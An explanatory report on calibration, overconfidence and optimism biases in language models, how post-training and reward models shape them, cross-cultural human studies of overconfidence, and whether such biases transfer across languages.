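# Whether trained-in judgment biases in language models vary across languages and cultures

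## Judgment biases and how training puts them into a model

A judgment bias is a systematic error in one direction when judging how likely or how certain something is. For example, a person may repeatedly expect building work to finish earlier than it does. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next, and they have judgment biases too. A model may put its chance of being right at 95% when it is right 70% of the time, or overestimate the prospects of new restaurants. Because the error comes from training, it recurs across questions.

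People ask these models questions in many languages, but most research on how models express confidence has used English. A model asked the same question in Japanese or Swahili may err by a different amount than in English, or even in a different direction. Any such differences may not resemble the ones psychologists have found between people of different countries. Understanding these possibilities requires a few concepts from forecasting and a rough picture of how developers train a model.

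### Confidence and accuracy

A probability judgment is a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how likely something is. It can concern an event (the bill will pass) or one's own answer (the capital of Palau is Ngerulmud). Researchers get these judgments from a language model in two main ways. They can read off the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test, or they can ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "very high" and record the reply. The two methods can give different results, and commercial models do not always expose their next-word probabilities.

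Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Among all the answers to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% are correct. A single answer cannot show this, so researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, commonly ten groups each ten points wide. In every group they take the distance between average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those distances, weighted by the size of the groups:

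ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the groups.

For example, a model might give five of its ten answers 95% confidence and get three of them right. Accuracy in that group is 60%, so the distance between confidence and accuracy is 35 points. If it gives the other five 65% confidence and gets four right, accuracy is 80% and the distance is 15 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 15 = 25 points.

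The vertical bars in the formula throw away the sign, and for a comparison between languages that matters a good deal. Three quite different models can each get seven of ten answers right and end up with the same ECE:

| Confidence given to the ten answers | Average confidence | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 95% (three right), five at 65% (four right) | 80% | 25 points | +10 points |
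| All ten at 95% | 95% | 25 points | +25 points |
| All ten at 45% | 45% | 25 points | −25 points |

A model could move from the second row to the third when the language changes, and its ECE would stay the same. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) makes the same criticism of ECE with regard to optimism, since a given ECE is compatible with a tilt towards good outcomes, towards bad ones, or no tilt.

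Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and exaggerating confidence raises the expected score. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.21 if it always states 70% confidence, and about 0.27 if it always states 95%. Statisticians call a measure a proper scoring rule if reporting one's actual confidence gives the best expected score.

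*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to evaluate 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always beat older ones. Two models scored better than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing despite reasonable accuracy. So confidence matches accuracy poorly in many current models, but not all.

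### Overconfidence and optimism

Overconfidence means being more confident than accurate, whatever the subject. Optimism bias means judging good outcomes too likely relative to bad ones. People often treat the two as the same in ordinary speech, but a forecaster can easily have one without the other.

Suppose Anna assesses twenty start-ups. She gives ten of them a 95% chance of success and the other ten a 95% chance of failure, and in each group seven turn out as she predicted. Her confidence is 95% and her accuracy is 70%, so she is badly overconfident. But she is not too optimistic, because she expected ten companies to succeed and ten did.

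Ben assesses twenty others. He gives ten an 80% chance of success, and six succeed. He gives the other ten a 60% chance of failure, and eight fail. His average confidence in his predictions is 70%, and he is right fourteen times out of twenty, also 70%, so he is not overconfident overall. But he is an optimist. He was too confident when he predicted success and not confident enough when he predicted failure, so his figures imply a success rate of 60% when the true rate was 40%.

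A finding that some model is overconfident in Korean therefore leaves open whether it is optimistic in Korean, and the two need separate tests.

### From base model to chat model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. This training favours good calibration, since a model that assigns 95% probability to words that turn up 70% of the time scores worse than one that assigns them 70%. A base model continues text and is awkward to use for anything else. Post-training turns it into a chat model, which follows instructions and gives the kind of answer people prefer.

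Developers usually start post-training by showing the model examples of good answers. In a widely used method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer, giving chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. The language model then writes many answers, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. If raters pick confident-sounding answers slightly more often than the content deserves, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and RLHF makes the language model sound more confident over thousands of updates, even if nobody asked for that.

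Raters do seem to mark down expressions of doubt, but they don't seem to reward expressions of certainty, and they favor plain statements over both. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four sets of preference data for weakeners (phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure") and strengtheners (phrases of certainty). Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% of the rejected texts and 2.72% of the chosen ones. An open reward model trained on the same data showed the same order of preference, with average scores of 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers with a strengthener and −1.86 for answers with a weakener.

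*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) adds that raters found fewer errors in more assertive texts. That could partly be because the assertive texts were better.

### Experiments on reward and confidence

Reward models also favor answers that come with a high numerical confidence score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took existing answers and attached a random confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Reward models rated the same answer higher when its confidence score was high, both for good answers and for those the original data marked as worse. The bias shrank but did not disappear when the researchers left out the instruction asking for a confidence score.

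The most persuasive part of the work shows that changing the reward can improve calibration. The researchers had the reward model score each answer with its confidence statement removed. They then added a bonus when a better-than-average answer had come with high confidence, or a worse-than-average answer with low confidence, and deducted points in the opposite cases. They used this method to train Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its ECE was 4.6 points, compared with 17.3 after ordinary RLHF, and its accuracy was almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the reward is one of the causes of miscalibration.

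RLHF does not always make calibration worse. Extra confidence does no harm to calibration if accuracy rises with it. In the same experiments, ordinary RLHF lowered Llama3-8B's ECE on four of six tests when the model answered directly, and accuracy rose on those four. Mistral-7B's ECE rose on most of the tests, but by less than two points.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the field, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The researchers did not measure how much of this bias passes into a language model trained on such scores.

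The most direct recent evidence on the combined effect of post-training comes from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). The paper compared the base and chat versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and used the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE, bringing the average from about 6 points to 22. ECE rose from 6 to 11 points in Llama 3.1 70B, but from 6 to 42 in Gemma 3 4B. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report had already described the same pattern, with a well-calibrated base model and a less well-calibrated chat version.

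As explained above, a rise in ECE does not by itself show overconfidence. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the chat models how confident they were in each of the four options separately. The four figures should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented the option as the model's own answer, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When it presented the option as the user's answer, the totals were lower, between 135% and 243%. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, also gave confidence ratings 8 to 22 points higher when an answer was framed as its own.

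Comparing base and chat versions measures only the combined effect of post-training, so it cannot show how much of the damage comes from reward models, example answers, or other parts of the process.

Overconfidence, too, is an avoidable by-product of post-training. Many developers now train models on problems with checkable answers and reward only correctness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such a reward does not supervise stated confidence, and describes a growing family of methods that add a proper scoring rule to the reward. The confidence a model states depends on which training method its developer used. The same seems to be true of optimism, which post-training raises in some model families and lowers in others.

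### Language, culture and raters

All of these experiments on reward and confidence used English. Studying the question in other languages requires separating three variables, because "the model behaves differently in Japan" could refer to any of them.

One is the language of the question, which researchers vary by translating a test, giving it to the same model and comparing the results. Most multilingual experiments on models do only this.

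The user's culture is another factor. English speakers in Lagos and Glasgow may type the same question, and a model that receives only the text has no basis for treating them differently. Culture can still matter if the user mentions where they live, or when they read the answer, since readers with different habits may interpret the same "I think" differently. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) separated the effect of language from differences between people by testing the same bilingual people in English and in their other language. Any change between the two sessions therefore could not come from having recruited different people.

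The last is the country of the raters. The reward model is trained on their preferences, and the language model trained with it serves every user. If the raters dislike hedging more than raters from other countries would, users everywhere may get fewer hedges, including those who write in a language that none of the raters speak. A clean test would compare two reward models trained on ratings of the same answers, in the same language, by raters from different countries. The evidence on raters above cannot replace this test, because Zhou and colleagues used only English text, and the participants in their separate study of how readers respond to hedges all lived in the United States.

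Language and culture are correlated. Most Japanese text comes from people raised in Japan, so a model that hedges more in Japanese may be reproducing the habits of Japanese writers. But the experiment changed only the language, so attributing the result to culture would require separate evidence.

A bias can vary in size between languages. If a model's accuracy is 20 points lower in Swahili than in English but its confidence is only 2 points lower, its overconfidence is 18 points greater in Swahili, and a correction worked out in English would be too small. A bias can also differ in sign. If the model is overconfident in English and underconfident in another language, the English correction would make the bias in the other language worse. The ranking of models can differ too, so a company that picks the best-calibrated model on an English test could get the wrong one for its customers in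 Indonesia.

Cho and Koshiyama compared optimism in seventeen models across six languages and found that the variance between models was 4.7 times the variance between languages. On their measure, the choice of model matters more than the choice of language. This is consistent with model rankings that mostly hold across languages, but it does not guarantee them. Two models with similar scores in English can swap places in another language even if the average scores barely change.

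## Overconfidence and optimism in people of different countries

Psychologists have compared confidence between countries since the 1970s, usually by asking students factual questions and recording how sure they are of each answer. Their results can be compared with how a model's behavior changes when the language of a question changes. The differences between countries depend a good deal on which kind of confidence the researchers measured, and they do not divide simply between East and West.

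The work began in the 1960s when Lawrence Phillips, who was studying probability judgments in the United States, noticed that students from Asia seemed to give different judgments from everyone else. Years later he and George Wright tested this in England with general-knowledge questions. *Culture and decision making* (Yates and de Oliveira, 2016), a review of the field, reports that when students said they were 80% sure of an answer, the English students were right about 67% of the time and the Chinese students about 52%. Later studies found similar overconfidence in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Indonesia.

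Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) found in *Probability Judgment Accuracy* that the difference appeared whether people answered in English or in their native language. It also appeared among managers and clerks as well as students. Unlike most experiments on language models, these early studies compared different people as well as different languages, and differences between the people mattered more than the language they used.

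### Overconfidence about score, rank and precision

Chinese respondents tend to be more overconfident than Americans on general-knowledge tests, but Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka (1996) reported that most people expect the opposite. This may be partly because "overconfidence" refers to several different errors, which Moore and Healy distinguished in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

Suppose Maria took a quiz of 20 questions and got 12 right, which put her in the middle of her class. If she thought she had 15 right, she overestimated her score. If she thought she had beaten 80% of the class, she overestimated her rank, which psychologists call overplacement. If she was 95% sure that her score was between 14 and 16, she overestimated the precision of her estimate.

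The same person can make these errors in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. So if a test happens to be harder in one country, people there can appear more overconfident than people elsewhere when researchers ask about their scores, but less overconfident when researchers ask about their rank.

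General-knowledge tests of overconfidence mostly concern how many questions people think they got right. Someone who averages 80% confidence over 29 questions in effect expects to get about 23 right. The popular image of the boastful American has more to do with how people think they compare with others. In a well-known 1981 study, Ola Svenson asked drivers to compare themselves with the other drivers in the room, and 93% of the Americans said they were more skillful than the median driver, against 69% of the Swedes. A country could easily come out high on one measure of overconfidence and low on the other.

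### China, Japan and the United States

Yates and colleagues reported three studies in 1989. Earlier comparisons of British and Asian participants had looked only at calibration, so nobody knew whose probability judgments were better overall. The questions may also have been harder for the Asian participants, and that alone could have made them look overconfident.

In the first study, 62 people in Beijing and 44 University of Michigan students answered the same 29 questions, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. The Beijing group were mostly psychology students, plus a few Peking University faculty members. For each question, participants picked one of two answers and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. The researchers chose questions they expected to be equally hard in both countries, and this seems to have worked. The Beijing group got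 slightly more right, but the difference could have been due to chance.

In the second study, 92 students at Hokkaido University in Japan answered 75 questions. Forty-nine came from sets used in Britain and the United States, and the researchers wrote 26 new ones about Japan, such as which of two prefectures has more people. Some accuracy measures depend on the number of questions, so the researchers scored the Japanese students on sets of 29 questions drawn from the 75. The table gives the median participant in each group.

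| | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +13.4 points | +7.2 points | +8.4 points |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 11.7 points | 8.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.209 |

The Chinese participants were nearly twice as overconfident as the Americans. The Japanese and American students did not differ reliably on any measure. Yet the Brier scores, which reflect both calibration and knowledge, did not differ significantly among the three countries. Someone who picked answers at random and always said 50% would score 0.25, and most participants in every country did better than that.

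A lot of the Chinese overconfidence came from claims of complete certainty. The Beijing participants gave 100% to almost half of their answers (47.7%), and about 83% of those answers were right. When they said 70%, they were right 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

In the third study, 60 students at Peking University and 54 at Michigan each estimated 20 quantities instead of choosing between two answers. Half were existing quantities, such as the length of the Yangtze or the area of Australia, and half were future ones, such as the temperature in Guangzhou or Miami a few days later. For each quantity, the students gave seven values, including a low value that they thought the truth had only a 1% chance of falling below and a high value that they thought it had only a 1% chance of exceeding. If they had been well calibrated, the truth would have fallen outside that range 2% of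 the time.

The true value fell outside the participants' ranges 47.6% of the time for the Americans and about 56% of the time for the Chinese. Asking for values in this way is known to exaggerate overconfidence, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the absolute figures. Both groups did better on future quantities than on existing ones, but the gap remained, with the Chinese ranges missing 53.2% of future values and the American ranges missing 41.4%. Wright and Wisudha had reported in 1982 that the difference between British and Asian participants did not extend to future events, but Yates and colleagues found no sign of this pattern.

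The samples were small and came from selective universities. The procedures also differed. The Beijing group in the first study saw the questions on a projector during a course on judgment, while the Americans worked through a booklet at their own speed. The Japanese students answered some different questions. These limitations seem unlikely to double a bias, but they make the exact figures less reliable than the direction of the difference.

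### How the most overconfident group could be equally accurate

The Chinese participants made up for their poor calibration with better discrimination, meaning their confidence differed more between right and wrong answers. A forecaster can have either skill without the other.

Suppose Clara and David each answer 20 questions and get 13 right. Clara says 70% every time, so she is only 5 points overconfident, but nobody can tell from her figures which answers to trust more. David says 90% for ten answers, of which eight are right, and 70% for the other ten, of which five are right. His average confidence is 80%, so he is 15 points overconfident. His figures still help people judge which answers to trust more, and he and Clara have the same Brier score, 0.23.

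Discrimination is the more valuable skill, because a simple correction can fix bad calibration. If David's friends know his habits, they can read his 90% as 80% and his 70% as 50%, which improves his score to 0.205. Reading Clara's 70% as 65% improves hers only to 0.2275, because no correction can add information that her answers lack.

A formula due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates the two skills:

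Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

The outcome variance depends only on the share of right answers. Discrimination measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence departs from overall accuracy. The calibration error uses the same kind of groups as the expected calibration error (ECE), but squares the distance between confidence and accuracy. Over all the answers in the first study, the figures were:

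- China: 0.2174 − 0.0205 + 0.0289 = 0.2258
- United States: 0.2189 − 0.0126 + 0.0141 = 0.2204

The Chinese participants had about twice the calibration error of the American participants and more than one and a half times their discrimination. Perfectly correcting both groups' calibration errors would lower the Chinese score to 0.197 and the American score to 0.206, reversing their order.

The Chinese answers also contained more noise, meaning variation in confidence unrelated to whether the answer was right. The discrimination result is weaker than the overconfidence result, because on Murphy's measure of it the Chinese participants did significantly better than the Americans but not significantly better than the Japanese.

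*Probability judgment accuracy for general knowledge* (1995) reports the same combination in Turkey, where participants discriminated better than Americans but were worse calibrated. The Beijing result is therefore less likely to be a fluke, and the combination is not unique to East Asia.

### What might explain the differences

People in some countries may use the top of the confidence scale more freely, so a Chinese student's "100%" might express the same belief as an American's "90%". Yates and colleagues thought this possible and said researchers should test it. The Turkish comparison tested it by having participants express their confidence as percentages, pie diagrams and odds. The national difference appeared in all three formats, which counts against a habit specific to percentages, but a general habit of stating beliefs boldly could still explain it.

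Paying people for accuracy is another check, since it gives them a reason to report what they believe. *Overconfidence is universal?* (Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the few earlier experiments that did this, payment didn't change Chinese participants' overconfidence, and either didn't change Americans' or increased it. If Chinese overconfidence were only a way of talking, one would expect payment to reduce it.

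Response habits also do not easily explain differences in discrimination, which is how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Adding ten points to every confidence rating would make a person more overconfident, but it would not improve their discrimination.

A group can also look overconfident because it knows less. Yates and de Oliveira describe a study of 33 countries by Stankov and Lee (2014), in which overconfidence was widespread but varied by region. Confidence differed little between countries but ability differed substantially, so Stankov and Lee attributed the variation in overconfidence to ability.

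Differences in question difficulty and schooling probably explain much of the variation around the world, without any special theory of culture. If people everywhere say they are about 70% sure, those who face harder questions or had less schooling will look more overconfident. But these differences can't explain the 1989 result, because the Chinese participants got at least as many answers right as the Americans. *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* (2018) also notes that research controlling for the proportion of correct answers has found greater overconfidence among Asians.

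Wright and his colleagues suggested that people in Britain tend to think in shades of probability and people in much of Asia more in absolutes. There is some evidence for this in how people talk. Yates and de Oliveira cite a study by Lau and Ranyard (2005), who asked Chinese and English participants open-ended questions about whether particular events would happen. The Chinese participants more often answered with a plain yes or no, or used a smaller range of phrases such as "probably".

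The idea that a shared Asian tradition makes people think in absolutes fits the large number of 100% answers in Beijing. It fits Japan less well, because Japanese students should then have shown at least some of the effect. Yates and colleagues concluded that a simple cultural explanation might not work, and suggested that technologically oriented societies such as Britain, Japan and the United States might demand more numerical precision. The Turkish result also seemed to favor a socioeconomic explanation. A handful of countries can't settle the question, since they differ in many other ways. But if the socioeconomic explanation is right, Chinese students should be better calibrated now than they were in the 1980s, because China has become far richer and more technological.

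**Holistic reasoning** is a style of thought that pays close attention to context and treats events as connected. Someone who reasons this way may find any outcome easy to explain and feel that it was bound to happen. Koreans do show strong hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that one knew it all along. In *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy*, Lechuga and Wiebe (2011) proposed that holistic reasoning might also account for overconfidence, and they found high overconfidence in Mexicans relative to Americans. But Yates and de Oliveira conclude that the data so far have not supported this explanation. It also wrongly predicts high overconfidence in Japan, which researchers usually count among the holistic cultures.

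People become less overconfident when they think of reasons they might be wrong. Some cultures may do less to encourage this, at school or elsewhere, so people stay with their first impression. Yates and de Oliveira find this explanation plausible, partly because it fits the findings from Japan. In 2010 research, Japanese participants who reasoned aloud about a problem spent far longer on it than Chinese or American participants. They also described themselves as more indecisive and were more likely to admire indecisive people.

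This explanation fits more of the evidence than the other cultural ones, but it leaves some things unexplained. Americans spent much less time deliberating than the Japanese did, yet the two groups were equally well calibrated in the 1989 paper. It's also not obvious why people who neglect counterarguments should be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Yates and colleagues separately suggested a possible reason, which is that Chinese society might reward people more for knowing what will happen than for giving it the right probability.

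### Ten coins and ten ranks

Muthukrishna and colleagues made the most serious challenge to broad claims about national overconfidence. They note that researchers often ask people how they rank against others and call the group overconfident if most say they are above average. But some of those people are above average, and researchers can't tell who is overestimating themselves without knowing each person's actual performance.

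The researchers recruited students at universities in Canada, Hong Kong and Japan, and analyzed data from 66 Canadians of European descent, 63 Canadians of East Asian descent, 109 Hong Kong Chinese and 81 Japanese. Every student took a mathematics test of 30 word problems and an empathy test, in which they identified emotions from 72 photographs of eyes, half European and half Asian. The researchers expected students to know their mathematical ability better than their empathy, since schools give a lot of feedback on mathematics.

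Before and after each test, students spread ten coins over ten boxes, one for each tenth of the students at their university, from bottom to top. A student who expected to come around the 65th percentile might put four coins on the 60s, two each on the 50s and 70s, and one each on the 40s and 80s. In the paid condition, students could keep the coins in the box that matched their actual rank. The researchers paid out on one of the four occasions, chosen at random, so students had reason to take each one seriously. In the unpaid condition, students used tokens with no cash value.

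The average position of a student's coins is the rank that student expects. Muthukrishna and colleagues subtract the student's actual rank from the expected rank and call the difference true overplacement. The older method subtracts 50 instead, which treats every student as average. The table shows true overplacement in percentile points for three of the eight conditions. The estimates come from a statistical model that adds up the separate effects of test, timing and payment.

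| | Empathy, before the test, unpaid | Empathy, before the test, paid | Mathematics, after the test, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Canadians | +10.5 | +13.7 | −0.8 |
| East Asian Canadians | +11.1 | +10.9 | −1.5 |
| Hong Kong Chinese | +6.3 | +10.1 | +5.2 |
| Japanese | −2.5 | +8.9 | +8.6 |

The left-hand column is closest to how psychologists have usually measured self-flattery, using a vaguely defined ability and no payment or feedback. It shows the familiar result that Canadians overrate their rank and Japanese students don't. The order is reversed in the right-hand column, where the Japanese students are the most overconfident of the four groups.

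Payment generally did not make people more accurate, though that was its purpose. Japanese students who were paid overplaced themselves by 11.4 points more than those who were not. Only 3.7 points of this difference came from expecting a higher rank. The rest arose because the paid students ranked lower on the tests. With 81 students divided between the two conditions, some of that gap in test rank could be due to chance.

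Muthukrishna and colleagues conclude that the effect of incentives is culturally specific, but their figures support this only weakly. The effect was statistically significant only in the Japanese group, which does not show that the groups differ from each other. The effect of payment was 8.3 points larger for Japanese students than for European Canadians, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to +21.5, so the data are compatible with no difference. One of the more striking reversals in the paper also rests on a very small difference. After the paid empathy test, the model's estimates are +6.93 for Japanese students and +6.88 for European Canadians.

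The evidence for the broader claim is stronger. Of the 32 combinations of group, test, timing and payment, 22% showed underconfidence. Taking the test made most groups more modest. The choice of method also mattered. After the paid empathy test, the Japanese appeared to be the least overconfident group under the older method, but were the most overconfident when judged against their actual ranks.

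The spread of the coins also shows how sure students were of their rank, since a student who is sure will put them close together. Hong Kong students spread their coins the most, followed by the Japanese, the European Canadians and the East Asian Canadians. Payment made the Hong Kong students spread their coins even further. Their uncertainty seems to contradict the finding that Chinese participants are too sure of themselves.

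The payment rule may be part of the reason. The student who expected to come around the 65th percentile, with a 40% chance of landing in the 60s, would keep four coins on average by putting all ten there, but only 2.6 by spreading them to match her beliefs. Because the procedure is not a proper scoring rule, a wide spread can reflect either doubt or a dislike of coming away with nothing. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using a proper rule in future. They also note that a single spread of coins cannot show whether a student's certainty was justified.

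The results don't overturn the 1989 ranking. Yates and colleagues compared each person's confidence with their accuracy, so they can't be faulted for ignoring performance. They also asked people about facts, not about how they ranked against others. The results are a much bigger challenge to the idea that East Asians are modest and Westerners boastful, which rests largely on how people compare themselves with others.

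### Optimism

In the best-known comparison of optimism between countries, *Cultural Variation in Unrealistic Optimism* (1995), Steven Heine and Darrin Lehman reported that Canadian students were more unrealistically optimistic about their futures than Japanese students. Their finding fitted a larger body of work on self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself in a flattering light.

Heine and Takeshi Hamamura later combined many such studies. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite their analysis as finding that East Asians scored 0.94 standard deviations below Westerners on a common self-esteem questionnaire and 1.16 below on a task in which people compare their own traits with their peers'. The gaps for Asian Americans were much smaller, at 0.32 and 0.53, which suggests that surroundings affect how people rate themselves.

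Muthukrishna and colleagues measured their own participants' self-esteem and asked them to rate their traits against their peers'. The Japanese students scored well below European Canadians on both measures, as expected. The Hong Kong students also had lower self-esteem than the European Canadians. But they rated their traits more favorably against their peers' than the European Canadians did, which reversed earlier results. East Asian Canadians did not differ reliably from European Canadians on either measure. The modest self-image is therefore much better established for Japan than for East Asia as a whole.

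Self-esteem scores are not a good measure of optimism or overconfidence, though. Across all 319 students, the correlation between self-esteem and true overplacement (overrating one's own rank) was −0.01.

Other evidence related to optimism is mixed. Yates and de Oliveira describe experiments in which Canadians and Americans remembered more of the positive than the negative information they had read about life events or products, while Japanese participants remembered both equally or favored the negative. However, Chinese participants were more likely than Canadians to name good things that had come of the SARS epidemic of the early 2000s, such as time to rest. In a hypothetical stock market, Canadians were more willing to buy shares that had been rising, while Chinese participants were more willing to buy shares that had been falling. This looks more like an expectation that trends will reverse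 than like pessimism. People with that expectation will seem optimistic in bad times and pessimistic in good ones, so a single average could easily hide the pattern.

Researchers also disagree about whether the usual test of unrealistic optimism works. In this test, people rate their own risk compared with the average person's, for instance from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). If the average answer for a bad event is below zero, researchers infer optimism, reasoning that a whole group can't be at below-average risk. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (2011) that perfectly rational people can produce the same result.

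Suppose, for example, that 10 people in a group of 100 will get a certain disease, and that everyone knows who they are. The 90 who will stay healthy correctly say that their risk is below the average of 10%, and might choose −1, since 0% is not much lower than 10%. The 10 who will fall ill choose +3, because the scale goes no higher. The average answer is then (90 × −1 + 10 × 3) / 100 = −0.6, so the group looks optimistic although nobody has made a mistake. With a rare good event, the same arithmetic makes accurate people look pessimistic.

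James Shepperd, William Klein, Erika Waters and Neil Weinstein replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013) that the criticism mainly applies to tests in which researchers infer bias from how a group's members, on average, compare themselves with other people. Researchers can also compare people's predictions with what happens to them, or with an estimate of each person's risk. These tests do not depend on averaging answers on a scale with a limited range.

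The objection weakens a comparison between countries less than it weakens the claim that people in general are optimists. If Canadians and Japanese rate the same events on the same scale, the artifact should push both averages in the same direction and would not by itself create a gap. A gap could still come from real differences in risk, or from people in one country being more reluctant to choose the ends of a scale. The finding that Canadians are more optimistic than Japanese is therefore reasonable evidence that the two groups answer differently, and weaker evidence that Canadians' expectations are further from the truth.

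### Which differences have been replicated

The best-replicated difference between countries is in overconfidence about factual answers. Studies have found more of it in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Malaysia, Indonesia and India, as well as in Turkey and Mexico, usually in comparison with Britain or the United States. There are exceptions, including a contrary study cited in *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments*. Much of the evidence comes from two overlapping groups of researchers, one around Wright and the other around Yates.

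Later studies also found Japan to be an exception. In *Cross-Cultural Variations in Probability Judgment Accuracy* (1998), by Yates and other colleagues, Japanese participants were again closer to Americans in confidence, and in the 2010 work they were sometimes underconfident.

The evidence is less clear on whether people in some countries are too sure of the precision of their estimates (overprecision). Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018), in *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, measured score, rank and precision separately and found more overprecision in traditionally collectivistic cultures, which put more weight on the group than on the individual. That agrees with the third study from 1989. The wide spread of the Hong Kong students' coins points the other way, but that was the weakest of the three tests because it could not check certainty against accuracy.

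Moore and colleagues found no systematic cultural difference in how far people overestimated their scores or their ranks. The result for ranks matches the instability that Muthukrishna and colleagues observed, but the result for scores is hard to reconcile with the general-knowledge studies. This may be because participants in those studies rated their confidence in each answer separately, which mixes a person's estimate of their score with excessive certainty about particular facts. If so, the cultural differences in those older studies may largely reflect excessive certainty.

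A language model that reproduced the best-established human pattern would be more overconfident in Chinese than in English on questions it answers equally well in both, and about as overconfident in Japanese as in English. If it were instead more overconfident in every language where it is less accurate, it would more closely resemble the 33-country study, in which confidence stayed much the same while ability varied. That pattern in the model would not be evidence that it had learned anything from the speakers' culture.

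## How training in one language changes confidence in others

A language model can be overconfident in Korean even if its developer did almost all of the post-training in English. Post-training changes parts of the model that handle many languages, so a habit learned from English examples can appear in other languages. How similar the effect is in Korean and English depends on how much the two languages share inside the model and how much knowledge the model has in each.

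### From English examples to a Korean answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers. A small model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 32. For every word or piece of a word, each layer takes in a long list of numbers, adjusts it based on the surrounding text and passes it on. These lists are the model's internal representations.

When someone asks a language model in Korean for the capital of Australia, the first layers mostly handle Korean spelling and grammar. By the middle layers, the representations look a lot like those for the same question in English. The last layers turn the result into Korean words.

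*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) reviews more than a dozen studies of how language models process different languages. The studies broadly agree that the layers closest to the input and output are the most specific to one language, but they disagree about the layers in between. Some find that models convert everything into a form shaped by their main training language, usually English, while others find a form that isn't tied to any particular language. In either case, a habit learned in one language could spread to others.

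If post-training favors confident answers and nearly all the examples are in English, it might change the middle layers so that a weakly learned fact produces nearly the same representation as a well-learned one. Korean questions pass through those layers too, so the model would also treat weakly learned facts as well-learned ones in Korean. The last layers would then give one option a high probability or state the answer in Korean without a hedge.

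The transfer could be incomplete for several reasons. Korean speakers often hedge with sentence endings, so training that makes "I think" rarer in English might not make the Korean equivalent rarer. A language with little training text may match the shared representations poorly. Some developers also post-train in many languages, which could strengthen or weaken the habit in each.

Even if training changed confidence by the same amount in every language, overconfidence could still differ, because the same training could raise accuracy in English but not in Yoruba, a West African language with little text online.

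### A probe for correctness

Kyriakou and colleagues tested whether models represent the likely correctness of an answer the same way across languages. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, thousands of short factual questions in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese, and used GPT-4.1 models to mark the answers. They then trained a probe, a very simple program that reads a model's internal representations, to predict whether answers in one language were right, and tested it on the other five languages.

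One can test how well the probe tells right answers from wrong ones by picking one of each at random and checking whether the right one scores higher. Guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers trained the probe on French in the main experiments, but they also repeated the experiments with every language. The table shows results for a probe trained on Llama's English answers to one of the two sets of questions.

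| Test language | Llama's answers that were right | Pairs the probe ranked correctly | Probe's expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38% | 78% | 13 points |
| French | 27% | 76% | 23 points |
| Spanish | 24% | 74% | 20 points |
| Polish | 26% | 72% | 41 points |
| Russian | 17% | 74% | 52 points |
| Japanese | 14% | 64% | 68 points |

The probe's ability to rank answers carried over well, except to Japanese, but its calibration did not. Only 14% of the Japanese answers were right, so the 68-point calibration error must come mostly from scores that were far too high.

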